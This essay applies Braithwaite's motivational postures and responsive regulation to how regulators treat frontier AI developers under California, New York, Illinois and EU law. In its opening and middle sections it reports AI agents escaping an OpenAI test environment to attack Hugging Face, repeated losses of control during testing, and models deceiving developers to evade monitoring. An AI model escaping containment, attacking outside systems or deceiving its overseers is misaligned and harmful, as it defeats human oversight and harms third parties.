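# Motivational postures and the regulation of frontier AI developers

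## Regulating AI developers by persuasion first and sanctions later

A motivational posture is a set of beliefs and attitudes by which a regulated party signals how close it wants to be to an authority. Valerie Braithwaite, a researcher at the Australian National University, developed the idea with colleagues in the 1990s while studying nursing homes and their regulators, and later applied it to taxpayers. The idea is associated with responsive regulation, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and becomes more or less coercive depending on how the regulated party behaves. Neither idea was developed for AI, but the few companies that train the most capable AI models now have legal safety duties, and the authorities overseeing them have to decide how hard to press each company.

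In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, investigated, issued subpoenas legally requiring OpenAI to hand over information, and sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But Bonta also writes that OpenAI told his office of more than 80 times it had lost control of agents during testing.

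A second, hypothetical developer has a similar escape and receives the same subpoena. It hands over its full incident log within a week, identifies the monitoring that failed and asks what the office wants it to change. Both companies lost control of their agents and have the same duty to respond. Should the regulator treat them alike?

There is a respectable case for regulatory formalism, the criminologist John Braithwaite's term for listing problems in advance, fixing the response to each and applying it to everyone. Valerie Braithwaite (2007) accepts in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* that this is efficient and consistent, and that for routine matters it works well most of the time. Responsive regulation instead adjusts the response to the person's conduct. In *The Theoretical Base for the ATO Compliance Model*, a 2003 note on the Australian Taxation Office, Braithwaite and Job compare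 a taxpayer who admits an omission with one who denies responsibility even after an expensive investigation. The office can interfere less with the first, who has already shown a willingness to put things right. They consider an intervention reasonable only if it goes no further than compliance requires, and what compliance requires depends partly on the person's history.

### The enforcement pyramid

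Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the theory in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. The theory centres on the enforcement pyramid, which orders a regulator's responses from persuasion at the base to removal from the market at the peak. The tax office's version has education and dialogue at the bottom, then enquiries and audits, then prosecution, with prison at the top.

Persuasion, at the base of the regulatory pyramid, should resolve most cases. This argument rests on Braithwaite and Job's assumption that most people see in themselves some interest in doing the right thing and will respond to an authority that encourages it. Coercing such people gains little and can do harm. Those who feel that an authority has treated them unfairly turn their anger on it, stop listening and look for allies among its other opponents, which leaves it with a more defiant population that costs more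 to manage. Dialogue also alerts the regulator early to faults in the rules. Valerie Braithwaite adds that people who take responsibility for regulating themselves can do better than the regulator would have known to ask. This matters in technical fields. She concedes that people can also use their lead over the regulator to avoid the rules, as the lawyers and accountants who design tax avoidance schemes do.

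Persuasion needs to be backed by sanctions. A party that cares only about its own interest will return to negotiations if each refusal brings a heavier sanction and it expects the sanctions to keep getting heavier. It therefore has to know what the higher sanctions are and believe that the regulator is able and willing to use them. Braithwaite and Job give the example of an unpaid tax bill, which leads first to a notice that the money has not arrived, then to a warning letter, interest, a penalty, and perhaps finally an automatic deduction from a rebate. They describe two mistakes, neither of which builds confidence in the system: nagging without ever acting, and staying silent for a long time and then imposing a very severe sanction.

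The regulator should say at the outset that it will increase sanctions if a developer refuses to cooperate and ease them once it does, and should then keep that promise. The reasons are partly fairness and partly psychological. According to this theory, an authority that threatens people's sense of themselves drives them further away, and reducing the threat lets more cooperative attitudes return.

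Braithwaite and Job set two conditions for starting with persuasion and moving to sanctions later. First, the regulator and the regulated party must be likely to deal with each other repeatedly, because neither can respond to the other's past conduct when fines are issued on the spot without regard to compliance history. Second, the rules must have a moral basis among those they bind. Otherwise, a regulator cannot bring a sanctioned firm back to willing cooperation, and the theory cannot deliver compliance. Both conditions are hard to meet in taxation, the field they study. Tax offices often treat each encounter with a person as if it were the only one, and a thriving avoidance industry follows the letter of the law while working around its purpose.

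The approach is also hard to carry out. Valerie Braithwaite acknowledges that it can take a lot of resources. She describes a study by Vivienne Waller of Australian tax officers who visited used-car dealers, supposedly to check business registrations and build a working relationship. The officers were unsure whether they were also meant to look for suspicious behaviour, though turning a friendly visit into an investigation is a poor way to begin persuading someone. The dealers did not believe the stated purpose, since the government already held the registration details.

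### The developers and their legal duties

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November by four advocacy groups, applies the label to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI arm of SpaceX. The plaintiffs' list leaves out Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The laws impose duties on any developer that crosses set thresholds, rather than naming companies.

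The main duty concerns the safety framework, a published document describing how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, international and industry schemes up to June 2026. It found that all nine require a safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication, though often in redacted form.

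California legislated first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists their duties: publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports, sharing their assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days. The bar for "catastrophic"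 is high, and CSIS put it at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage across the American bills.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework (Davis Polk, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours. The state is also setting up a dedicated office that can make its own rules. Large developers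 must file a disclosure with that office and, under the text published by the New York State Senate, share its running costs. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that registration had opened.

The definition of an incident is narrower than the word suggests. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, it includes a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. An escape like the one at OpenAI, which injured no one as far as public accounts show, would probably count only under the deception clause, and a company could argue either way about whether that clause applies.

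Illinois requires more outside checking than California or New York. Its law, SB 315, dates from July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires published frameworks and incident reports much like those in the other two states. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Legislators in California and New York both included compulsory outside evaluation in their bills but later removed it. Under California's final text, developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

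The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and regulators can also designate smaller models. Companies may sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code spells out the safety framework, the risk assessments and incident-reporting deadlines that vary with severity. CSIS judged that the European regime covers more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

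No federal statute in the United States does what these state laws do, and the federal government may yet override them. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026, two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block a model's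 release (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these proposals had become law when New York began registering developers. For now, federal oversight before a model's release relies on voluntary arrangements, including agreements by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, evaluate their models.

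### Whether the theory's conditions hold

Repeated encounters look assured. There are few frontier developers, they release models often, and each release brings a new transparency report.

The moral basis is harder to judge. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. Twenty companies signed safety commitments for a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Anthropic published its own transparency proposal for legislators to use. But the industry fought SB 1047, a stricter California bill that required developers to be able to shut a model down, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's requirement for outside evaluation met what CSIS calls "fierce opposition" and was later dropped. Companies and legislators seem to agree that developers should write and publish safety plans. It is much less clear whether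 they agree that outsiders should check those plans, and the Illinois audits will be an early test.

### Why attitude matters as well as record

A regulator would normally judge a company by its record, but there is little record so far. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Regulators also get most of their information from the companies themselves. OpenAI says it discovered the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. An incident therefore reaches the regulator only if the company's monitoring catches it and its lawyers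 decide that it meets the legal definition. A company may have a clean record because it is careful or because it does not look hard for incidents.

A small office also could not investigate every incident. The advocacy groups behind the Irreplaceable Education Fund suit cite reports that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar losses of control. The office would have to choose which companies to question first and whose answers to accept.

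A company's attitude can help a regulator decide how to respond to a breach. Suppose two companies each file an incident report a week late. If one wants the reporting system to work, a telephone call will probably settle the matter. If the other has been studying the definition of an incident to avoid having to report, it will learn little from the call except that the regulator noticed. The late reports alone do not show which company is which. Valerie Braithwaite's five postures (commitment, capitulation, resistance, disengagement and game playing) are an attempt to describe this difference. Braithwaite and Job argue that postures give information about whether a regulated party shares the regulator's goals and trusts it to act fairly. Both affect how the party will respond to the next warning or penalty.

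Companies have a strong incentive to fake a good attitude, and a regulator who believes them may be too lenient with a dangerous one. Under the Australian tax model, officers note both how serious the offence was and how far the offender is critical of its own conduct and ready to make amends. The invented developer would therefore get a lighter response than a company that had really stonewalled, but it would still have to answer for the escape.

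## The five postures and what separates them

Valerie Braithwaite derived the five postures from questionnaires answered by nursing home directors and taxpayers. In *Defiance in Taxation and Governance*, Braithwaite (2009) describes postures as accounts people give of themselves, as distinct from hidden or unconscious motives. These accounts have to feel right to the person giving them and look right to everyone else. A regulator can therefore observe a posture more easily than a motive, though people can also fake a posture for an audience.

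### Social distance

A posture communicates social distance, which is how little someone likes an authority and defers to it. The term comes from Emory Bogardus, who described in 1928 how American citizens distanced themselves from immigrant groups they saw as a threat to their own standing. Braithwaite points out that these immigrants had little power, whereas a tax office can take people to court, so taxpayers have to keep adjusting their distance as the authority's behaviour changes.

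Liking and deference usually go together, but not always. In a chapter of *Regulatory Theory* (ed. Drahos, 2017), Braithwaite gives the example of an employee who may admire a supervisor but ignore her career advice, or may think little of her but follow all of it because she can help with promotion.

Some distance from authority is desirable. The psychologists Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton, who studied why people commit atrocities on orders, wanted citizens to stand far enough from authority to judge a command for themselves. Braithwaite agrees, but adds that people must also be close enough to understand what the authority wants and to tell it what is going wrong. She thinks taxation suffers from too much distance.

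### Five replies to the same demand

*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) illustrates the postures with an imagined regulator who tells a nursing home to jump over a bar. The table pairs the home's reply for each posture with the gist of a survey statement from *The threat of taxation* (Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart, 2005), used to measure the same posture among taxpayers.

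| Posture | Definition | The nursing home's reply | Survey statement, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Embracing the regulator's mission and feeling bound to support it | We jump as high as we can. | On the whole, I pay tax willingly. |
| Capitulation | Doing what the authority asks, to the letter, without embracing the purpose | We jump just high enough to clear the bar. | If I cooperate with the tax office, it will probably cooperate with me. |
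| Resistance | Openly opposing how the authority uses its power, from inside the system | You have no right to ask this, and here is where the bar should be if you want to help residents. | People should not let the tax office push them around. |
| Disengagement | Ignoring the authority and carrying on as before | Whatever next? Hand me a drink. | Failing to do what the tax office wants would cost me no sleep. |
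| Game playing | Studying the rules closely in order to escape their purpose | You say two metres, but our lawyers say 1.5, and not before 2008. By then we may hold a different licence. | I enjoy hunting for the grey areas in tax law. |

Taxpayers rated 29 such statements on a five-point scale, so each had a score on all five postures. People can hold several at once. Braithwaite and her co-authors describe a nurse under police investigation for abuse. She tells everyone that nobody is gentler with patients, resents the interrogation, looks for ways to discredit the witness and thinks about leaving the industry. If the police offer her a deal, she will probably take it quickly. *Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Tan and Braithwaite, 2018) likewise found that small-business taxpayers in New Zealand cooperated in some circumstances and defied the authority in others. Calling a company a game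 player therefore means only that game playing is its strongest posture at the time.

### Telling similar postures apart

On the day of an inspection, a committed home and a capitulating one can look the same because both meet the standard. The committed manager keeps improving afterwards because she believes in the purpose. The capitulating manager relaxes until the next inspector complains, a pattern that Braithwaite and colleagues call yo-yo compliance. They found that capitulation was the dominant posture among managers in the United States, who would do what regulators asked as long as other homes faced the same standard and the payment system covered the cost. If either condition failed, managers showed some resistance. A firm can also capitulate without being cynical, because it thinks the authority is probably legitimate and simply wants to avoid trouble.

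Resisters in the nursing homes argued with inspectors, complained to the inspectors' superiors and often took part in industry associations, while disengaged managers kept away. One director of nursing said in 1989 that the backward homes of New South Wales stayed out of the associations and skipped professional meetings because they were embarrassed at having fallen behind. An authority will hear constantly from resisters and hardly at all from the disengaged, so it may easily misjudge which group is more distant from it.

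The resister's claim that the regulator has "no right" to ask is a little misleading. Braithwaite and colleagues defined resistance in 2007 as opposition both to a regulator's power and to how it uses that power. Two years later, Valerie Braithwaite defined it more narrowly, saying that resisters object to the form a constraint takes and want the authority to change course, whereas people who deny that the authority may constrain them at all are dismissive. The narrower definition is more useful, and the resisting nursing home still fits it, because the home goes on to say what the standard should be and expects somebody to set one. Similarly, taxpayers who organise a protest against an unfair tax want the government's attention, unlike an adviser who sells ways around the tax.

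Game playing and capitulation are harder to tell apart, because both can satisfy the letter of a rule. A capitulating nursing home accepts the regulator's reading of the rule, while a game player brings its own. Game players need not be resentful. Braithwaite and colleagues describe them as knowing the codes extremely well and seeing regulators as fellow players on the other team. A regulator might learn which kind of firm it is dealing with by correcting an ambiguity in the rule. A capitulating firm will probably adopt the corrected version, perhaps with some grumbling, while a game player will start looking for another gap.

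Posture is also different from compliance. Compliance, in the sense of an outcome, is specific and observable, such as whether a firm filed its report on time. A posture is a set of attitudes, and it can conflict with the outcome. Braithwaite cites research on immigrant street vendors in Chicago who believed in paying taxes because taxes pay for things like good schools. But they expected little of the money to reach their own poor neighbourhoods, so they evaded tax and saved up to move away or to pay for their children's education. They held some of the beliefs that go with commitment while breaking the law, whereas a game player may file a technically perfect tax return.

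### How one scale became two

Braithwaite first arranged the postures on a single line. Distance increased from commitment through capitulation and resistance to disengagement, as Braithwaite and Job explain. Game playing, which she added when she turned to taxation, had no obvious place on this line. A game player may read every ruling and talk to the tax office often, so he gives it far more attention than a disengaged taxpayer does, but he is no more willing to be guided by it. He does not belong with the resisters either, since he may have no complaint about how the office treats people.

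Braithwaite also analysed the survey answers using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that rise and fall together. The results suggested two dimensions. Commitment and capitulation fell at one end of the first, with resistance at the other. Disengagement and game playing formed the second. In *The threat of taxation*, Braithwaite and colleagues connect cooperation and resistance with how much people like the authority, and disengagement and game playing with how much status people are prepared to give it, which is close to what Braithwaite elsewhere calls deference. They call the second dimension dissociation. In her 2009 book, Braithwaite calls it dismissiveness, and the behaviour that goes with it dismissive defiance.

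The measurements are fairly rough. The scales that make up each dimension had reliability coefficients of about 0.55, and researchers often look for 0.7 or more, so a score on either dimension can't replace knowing which of the five postures is involved. One end of the dismissiveness dimension also has no corresponding posture, though in theory it describes people who simply expect authority to control them.

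Resistant people also tend to be dismissive, but some are much more one than the other. Braithwaite's example of dismissiveness without much resistance is the BBC series *Grumpy Old Men*, whose participants complained about the absurdity of holidays and Christmas and then went along with both. Authorities can confuse the two kinds of defiance. She cites press reports that the United States used anti-terrorism laws against peace protesters and that New Zealand used them against environmentalists and Maori activists. These groups were demanding that governments act differently, which is resistance.

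### Threat and the three selves

Braithwaite explains the postures by starting from the idea that every authority threatens people, because it can stop them from doing as they please. A tax office also takes their money. An authority also threatens people's good opinion of themselves when it tells them they have done wrong. They can protect that opinion by moving closer to the authority and seeing themselves as its allies, or by moving so far away that its criticism no longer hurts.

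In her chapter for Drahos, Braithwaite describes three selves that respond to the threat. The moral self sees itself as good, competent and law-abiding, and looks for safety in working with the regulator. The grievance self feels oppressed and unappreciated, and expects unreasonable demands. The status-seeking self pursues personal achievement and keeps the regulator from getting in the way. Everyone has all three, and their relative strength changes with circumstances.

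A weak moral self leads to resistance when the grievance self is strong, and to dismissiveness when the status-seeking self is strong. Suppose a regulator fines a company for a late report. If the managers feel singled out, and nobody has ever acknowledged the care they take, the theory predicts that they will argue with the regulator. If they are thinking mainly about beating a rival to market, the theory predicts that they will ignore the fine or look for a way around the next deadline.

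Braithwaite's earlier work gives grievance a larger role. In 2005 she and her co-authors described three ways of coping with the threat of tax: seeing it as a contribution to society, feeling oppressed by it, or taking control of how much one pays. These correspond roughly to the three selves. Braithwaite and Reinhart (2013), in *Deterrence, Coping Styles and Defiance*, found resistance when feeling oppressed outweighed thinking morally, and dismissive defiance when feeling oppressed and taking control together outweighed thinking morally. On this account, a sense of grievance contributes to both kinds of defiance.

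The 2013 version is probably the better guide, since it rests on survey data and the 2017 chapter is a short overview. It also gives regulators a reason to reconsider their own role, because unfair treatment could help push a company from arguing into game playing. A company now looking for loopholes may once have had a complaint that nobody answered.

### Regulatory ritualism

The theory also draws on the sociologist Robert Merton, who asked what people do when they cannot reach the goals their society values by the means it approves. Merton described five "modes of adaptation". Conformists accept both the goals and the means. Innovators keep the goals but use other means, including crime. Ritualists give up on the goals but keep using the approved means, retreatists abandon both, and rebels want to replace both. Braithwaite compares disengagement to retreatism. The other postures correspond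 less closely to Merton's modes. A game player uses approved means to avoid the goal, which is almost the reverse of what an innovator does.

Braithwaite and colleagues apply Merton's idea of ritualism to regulation. Regulatory ritualism means following the approved procedures while losing sight of the goal they serve. They saw it in an American nursing home where inspectors had required the staff to write goals into residents' care plans. The staff complied by writing goals that were easy to meet, such as a resident smoking in his room on only three days a week. Meanwhile, the home had rats, and nobody had trained the staff in resuscitation. A patient whose heart had stopped died, and a paramedic complained that two nurses had stood waiting for the ambulance.

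The inspectors were also going through the motions. They believed that the home should probably close, but they responded weakly because a lawyer had given them a rough time in another case and they did not want that to happen again. Ritualism can therefore affect both inspectors and managers, and Braithwaite and colleagues argue that it spreads from one to the other. Managers who see inspectors checking only for formal compliance learn to do no more than satisfy those checks.

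Capitulation and game playing are the two ritualistic postures. A capitulating manager performs the procedure because the inspector wants it, and does nothing more. A game player uses the procedure to defeat its purpose. American nursing homes had to record each resident's condition in a coded assessment called the Minimum Data Set, and some nurses became specialists in coding residents as sicker or healthier than they were, whichever suited the home. They had to be subtle, because an alert inspector would recognise flagrant miscoding as fraud. Braithwaite and colleagues conclude that the system's main effect was to move the most talented nurses from giving care to gaming quality indicators.

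The other postures are less suited to ritual. Committed managers care about the goal, resisters object openly to the procedure, and disengaged managers do not bother with it. Large companies may prefer ritual to open argument. Some American chains taped the meetings at which inspectors presented their findings, so that they could correct any manager who argued. If a big firm's managers raise no objections, it may be because they have been trained not to argue, even if they are unhappy with the regulator.

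### Other ways of classifying firms

In 1984, Robert Kagan and John Scholz proposed a shorter list for regulators, which divides firms that break rules into three types. Amoral calculators break the law when it pays, and the regulator should deter them. Political citizens disagree with a rule on principle, and the regulator should negotiate with them and try to persuade them. Organizational incompetents fail to manage their own compliance, and the regulator should help them as a consultant would. Braithwaite and colleagues began their research by testing this typology, but found that Australian nursing home regulators did not think in these terms.

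The two schemes overlap in places. Political citizens are essentially resisters. Amoral calculators look like game players, but a calculator weighs the penalty for breaking a rule, while a game player may stay within the letter of the rule and never risk a penalty. Disengaged firms have no real counterpart in Kagan and Scholz's scheme. Braithwaite and colleagues report that dismissive people do not weigh threats rationally, so a regulator that mistook a disengaged firm for an amoral calculator might keep raising a fine that the firm was ignoring. Because Kagan and Scholz were explaining why firms break the law, they had no reason to separate firms that obey out of conviction from firms that obey to avoid trouble. This difference matters a great deal when rules are new and incomplete.

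The postures do not show whether a firm is competent to comply. A firm can embrace the regulator's mission, which would make its posture commitment, and still lack the staff or skill to do what the law requires. A regulator that looked only at posture would not see that the firm needed help. The Australian tax office dealt with this problem by recording the causes of non-compliance separately. According to Braithwaite and Job, these include ignorance, financial hardship, opportunity and the cost of complying. A developer may miss a dangerous behaviour in its model because nobody yet knows how to test for it, so an AI regulator would need a similar record of causes.

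Christine Oliver's 1991 typology was developed for organisations. It describes how those that do not simply give in to outside pressure bargain, conceal what they are doing, try to win over or control the source of the pressure, or defy it. Braithwaite sees a parallel between Oliver's three forms of defiance (dismissing the pressure, challenging the rules and attacking the authority) and disengagement, game playing and resistance. But Oliver was describing tactics that an organisation selects to protect its stability and legitimacy. Postures concern a person's self-respect, and a person who adopts one is asking the authority for understanding as well as a particular outcome. Oliver's account may sometimes be a more natural fit for a company with lawyers and lobbyists on its staff.

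### Two hard cases

An AI developer might file every incident report early and in full while paying for a campaign to repeal the law that requires the reports. Its daily conduct is best described as capitulation and its politics as resistance. Despite its perfect record, it is not committed, because it does not embrace the regulator's goals. It is not playing games either, because it does not try to escape the law's purpose while the law stands.

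If the developer instead wanted no authority to have any say over its models, its objection would be dismissive, even though it neither ignores the regulator nor exploits the rules. None of the five postures accurately describes a firm that openly rejects an authority's right to govern it but still obeys it. A regulator might reasonably treat such a firm as a resister, but should not expect a fairer rule to win it over.

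Another developer tests its models more thoroughly than the law requires and publishes more of the results, but refuses to let a state inspector see its testing records. It shares the regulator's goal, but its posture is not commitment, because commitment includes a sense of duty to support the regulator's work and this developer will not accept the regulator's help or scrutiny.

When a developer claims to exceed the rules but refuses an inspection, its posture depends on why it refuses. If it argues that the inspection would expose its trade secrets and offers to let in an independent auditor instead, it is resisting. If it thinks the inspectors are too ignorant to be worth answering and carries on as before, it is disengaged. If it publishes generously on easy subjects to keep inspectors away from difficult ones, it is game playing. Until someone outside the company sees the records, the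 regulator cannot be sure that the developer exceeds the rules.

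## What surveys and inspections show about postures and compliance

Australia's federal government began monitoring nursing homes against new standards in 1987, so researchers could compare managers' attitudes to the regulator with its inspectors' findings in the homes that Valerie Braithwaite studied. Research on taxpayers has relied mostly on self-reported conduct, and the link between posture and conduct looks much weaker there.

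### Nursing homes and their inspectors

Makkai and Braithwaite's *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994) describes a sample of 410 nursing homes that inspectors visited between 1988 and 1990 in large cities in New South Wales, Queensland, South Australia and Victoria. The researchers interviewed each home's director of nursing and followed the homes over time, so they could see whether the director's attitude and the home's compliance later changed. They did not have to rely on the director's own account of the care or of any improvement.

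Valerie Braithwaite, John Braithwaite, Diane Gibson and Toni Makkai published the results on postures in 1994. According to the summary in *Regulating Aged Care*, resistance and disengagement were associated with the worst compliance. Resisters often became cooperative. They lost many arguments with inspectors but won some, and after seeing an inspector admit a mistake, they were more willing to concede other points. Those who saw the regulator as coercive were less likely to become cooperative.

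The inspection programme was new, and some of this early resistance might have faded whatever the inspectors did. Braithwaite and colleagues write that relations usually recovered where the dispute had been about process and the regulator gave directors time to adjust, but did not recover where directors had also lost hope in the regulator's goals. State regulation of AI is also new, so a developer's objections in the first year may be a poor guide to its attitude in the third.

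Disengaged directors seldom changed their minds. Most eventually left, as regulators pressed them, owners grew anxious and staff tired of covering for them. An industry's average compliance improves when such people leave, even if nobody who stays becomes more committed. Some of the disengaged matrons the researchers met in England and Australia in the 1980s were alcoholics or had depression. Illness could have caused both their bad care and their indifference to inspectors, in which case a better attitude to the regulator would have done little to improve the care.

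The 1994 study could not test game playing, because Braithwaite added that posture later. *Regulating Aged Care* associates game playing with poor and persistent non-compliance, but its nursing home examples of the posture come from fieldwork. The book reports the 1994 results in words, without effect sizes, so readers can tell which managers ran the worst homes but not how much worse those homes were. A regulator therefore could not use the results to decide how much weight to give a posture alongside an inspection record.

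Other papers from the same project looked at how inspectors treated managers. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* compares three kinds of inspection team. Homes improved significantly after visits from teams that believed in reintegrative shaming, which means clearly expressing disapproval of what someone did while still treating that person as a decent member of the community. Homes visited by teams with a more stigmatising attitude got worse by about the same amount, and those visited by tolerant, understanding teams fell in between.

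*Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) reports that managers' feeling of being trusted was also associated with improvement. But inspectors intervened more and showed less trust where a home seemed at risk of slipping into poor care, so the association may partly reflect inspectors trusting homes that were already likely to do well.

The evidence on fairness is less encouraging. The idea that people care more about fair treatment than about expected gains and losses comes from research on why individuals obey the law. Makkai and Braithwaite presented their *Procedural Justice* (1996) as the first quantitative test of this idea on corporate compliance. Among 341 chief executives of small organisations, they found only mixed support for the claim that perceived fairness explained changes in compliance.

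Factors other than attitudes to the regulator may also explain compliance. Makkai and Braithwaite found some support for deterrence, since executives who thought inspectors were likely to detect violations tended to run more compliant homes. An article from the IIRP, an institute for restorative practices, describes Ann Jenkins's finding that managers' confidence in their own ability predicted later compliance. *Regulating Aged Care* adds that homes complied better when the director of nursing had some independence from the owner's control of money and staff.

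### What 2,040 taxpayers said about themselves

Valerie Braithwaite's main test on taxpayers used the Community Hopes, Fears and Actions Survey, which went to a random sample of Australians in 2000. The researchers approached 7,754 people, and 2,040 replied, about 26 per cent. Respondents rated the 29 statements that measure the postures and reported how they had handled their tax.

About 92 per cent endorsed commitment, but only 52.2 per cent reported no evasion-related act, which leaves 47.8 per cent who reported at least one. If both figures cover the same respondents, the 8 per cent who did not endorse commitment could make up at most about a sixth of those who reported such an act. The rest, at least about five in six, also endorsed commitment.

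The same person can count as both committed and an evader. On a five-point scale, mild agreement that one pays tax willingly may be enough to count as commitment, and a single small lapse is enough to count as evasion. Commitment is nearly useless for picking out evaders because almost everyone endorses it.

The correlations confirm this. Braithwaite found a correlation of −.05 between commitment and evasion (breaking the law to pay less tax), and of .17 between game playing and avoidance (reducing tax by arrangements that at least claim to be legal). Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of the variation in one measure that the other can account for. Commitment can therefore account for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in evasion, and game playing for about 3 per cent of the variation in avoidance.

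Suppose the respondents are split in half by game playing and again by avoidance. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of .17 means that about 55 of every 100 people in the more game-playing half would also be in the half that avoids more, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. For commitment and evasion, a correlation of −.05 means that about 48 of every 100 people in the more committed half would be in the half that evades more. With 2,040 respondents, even a correlation that small can pass a conventional test of statistical significance, so significance is little help here in deciding whether an official should act on it.

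Poor measurement probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is, because the posture scales are short and people forget or conceal what they have done. A generous correction would assume that the measures of game playing and avoidance are each only as reliable as the two broad dimensions, resistance and dismissiveness (about .55). This would raise the correlation from .17 to about .31, and the shared variance to just under 10%. A correlation of that size would be useful to an office sorting thousands of files, but it would be a weak reason to treat any one taxpayer as a cheat.

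Opportunity is probably another reason why postures are only weakly linked to compliance. An employee whose tax is deducted from his wages has few chances to evade it, even if he has little respect for the tax office, while a tradesman who is committed to paying tax but often paid in cash has many.

The two broad dimensions, resistance and dismissiveness, also overlap only slightly. Braithwaite and colleagues found a correlation of .28 between them, or about 8 per cent of shared variance, among taxpayers who said they had never been in conflict with the tax office, a group that came partly from this survey. Anger with the office therefore only weakly predicts whether someone accepts its authority.

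The survey had a low response rate, and disengaged taxpayers are unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire about tax, so it may well have missed many of the people whose posture matters most. Braithwaite and colleagues concede that the figures also depend on respondents' honesty, but note that the proportions admitting to offences such as not filing a return were about what one would expect from other knowledge.

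### Taxpayers in a fight with the tax office

A regulator learns the most about companies during disputes, although it meets most of them in ordinary times. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of Australians invested in mass-marketed schemes that promised large tax deductions. The deductions grew from A$54 million in 1993–94 to more than A$1 billion in 1997–98. The tax office decided that the schemes were unlawful avoidance and sent new tax bills to the investors, who included teachers, miners and sports celebrities. It claimed up to six years of back tax, plus interest of 13.86 per cent a year and a penalty of 10 per cent of the unpaid tax, reduced from the usual 50 per cent.

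The investors were furious. Their accountants and financial planners had sold them the schemes as legitimate, and the office seemed to be calling them cheats. Thousands complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, groups of investors raised money for legal action, and most refused to pay.

*Taxation threat, motivational postures, and responsive regulation* (Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart 2007) compared 2,292 of these investors with 3,253 randomly selected taxpayers and found that all three ways of coping with the threat of tax (thinking morally, feeling oppressed and taking control) were stronger among the investors. *Regulating Aged Care* cites this study for the claim that all five postures become stronger during an enforcement crisis. The example of the nurse under police investigation makes this claim plausible, but it is broader than the study's data support.

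The 2005 version of the study, which compared the investors with 2,605 taxpayers who had no dispute, gives the details. In the table, a positive number means the attitude was stronger among the investors. The last column comes from a logistic regression, which estimates how each attitude helps distinguish the two groups with the other five held constant. Its coefficients depend on the units of each scale, so their signs are more informative than their sizes.

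| Attitude | Simple correlation with being an investor | Coefficient with the other attitudes held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance (as against cooperation) | .39 | 0.76 |
| Dismissiveness | −.30 | −1.61 |
| Thinking morally | .06 | 0.39 |
| Feeling oppressed | .32 | 0.18 |
| Taking control | .00 | 0.29 |
| Believing the tax office fair | −.53 | −1.34 |

The investors were more resistant but less dismissive. Dismissiveness combines disengagement and game playing, so at least one of the two must have been weaker among the investors in this comparison. The finding about coping depends partly on statistical adjustment. Before the adjustment, the investors scored no higher on taking control and barely higher on thinking morally. After it, they scored higher on taking control, and the difference in thinking morally grew.

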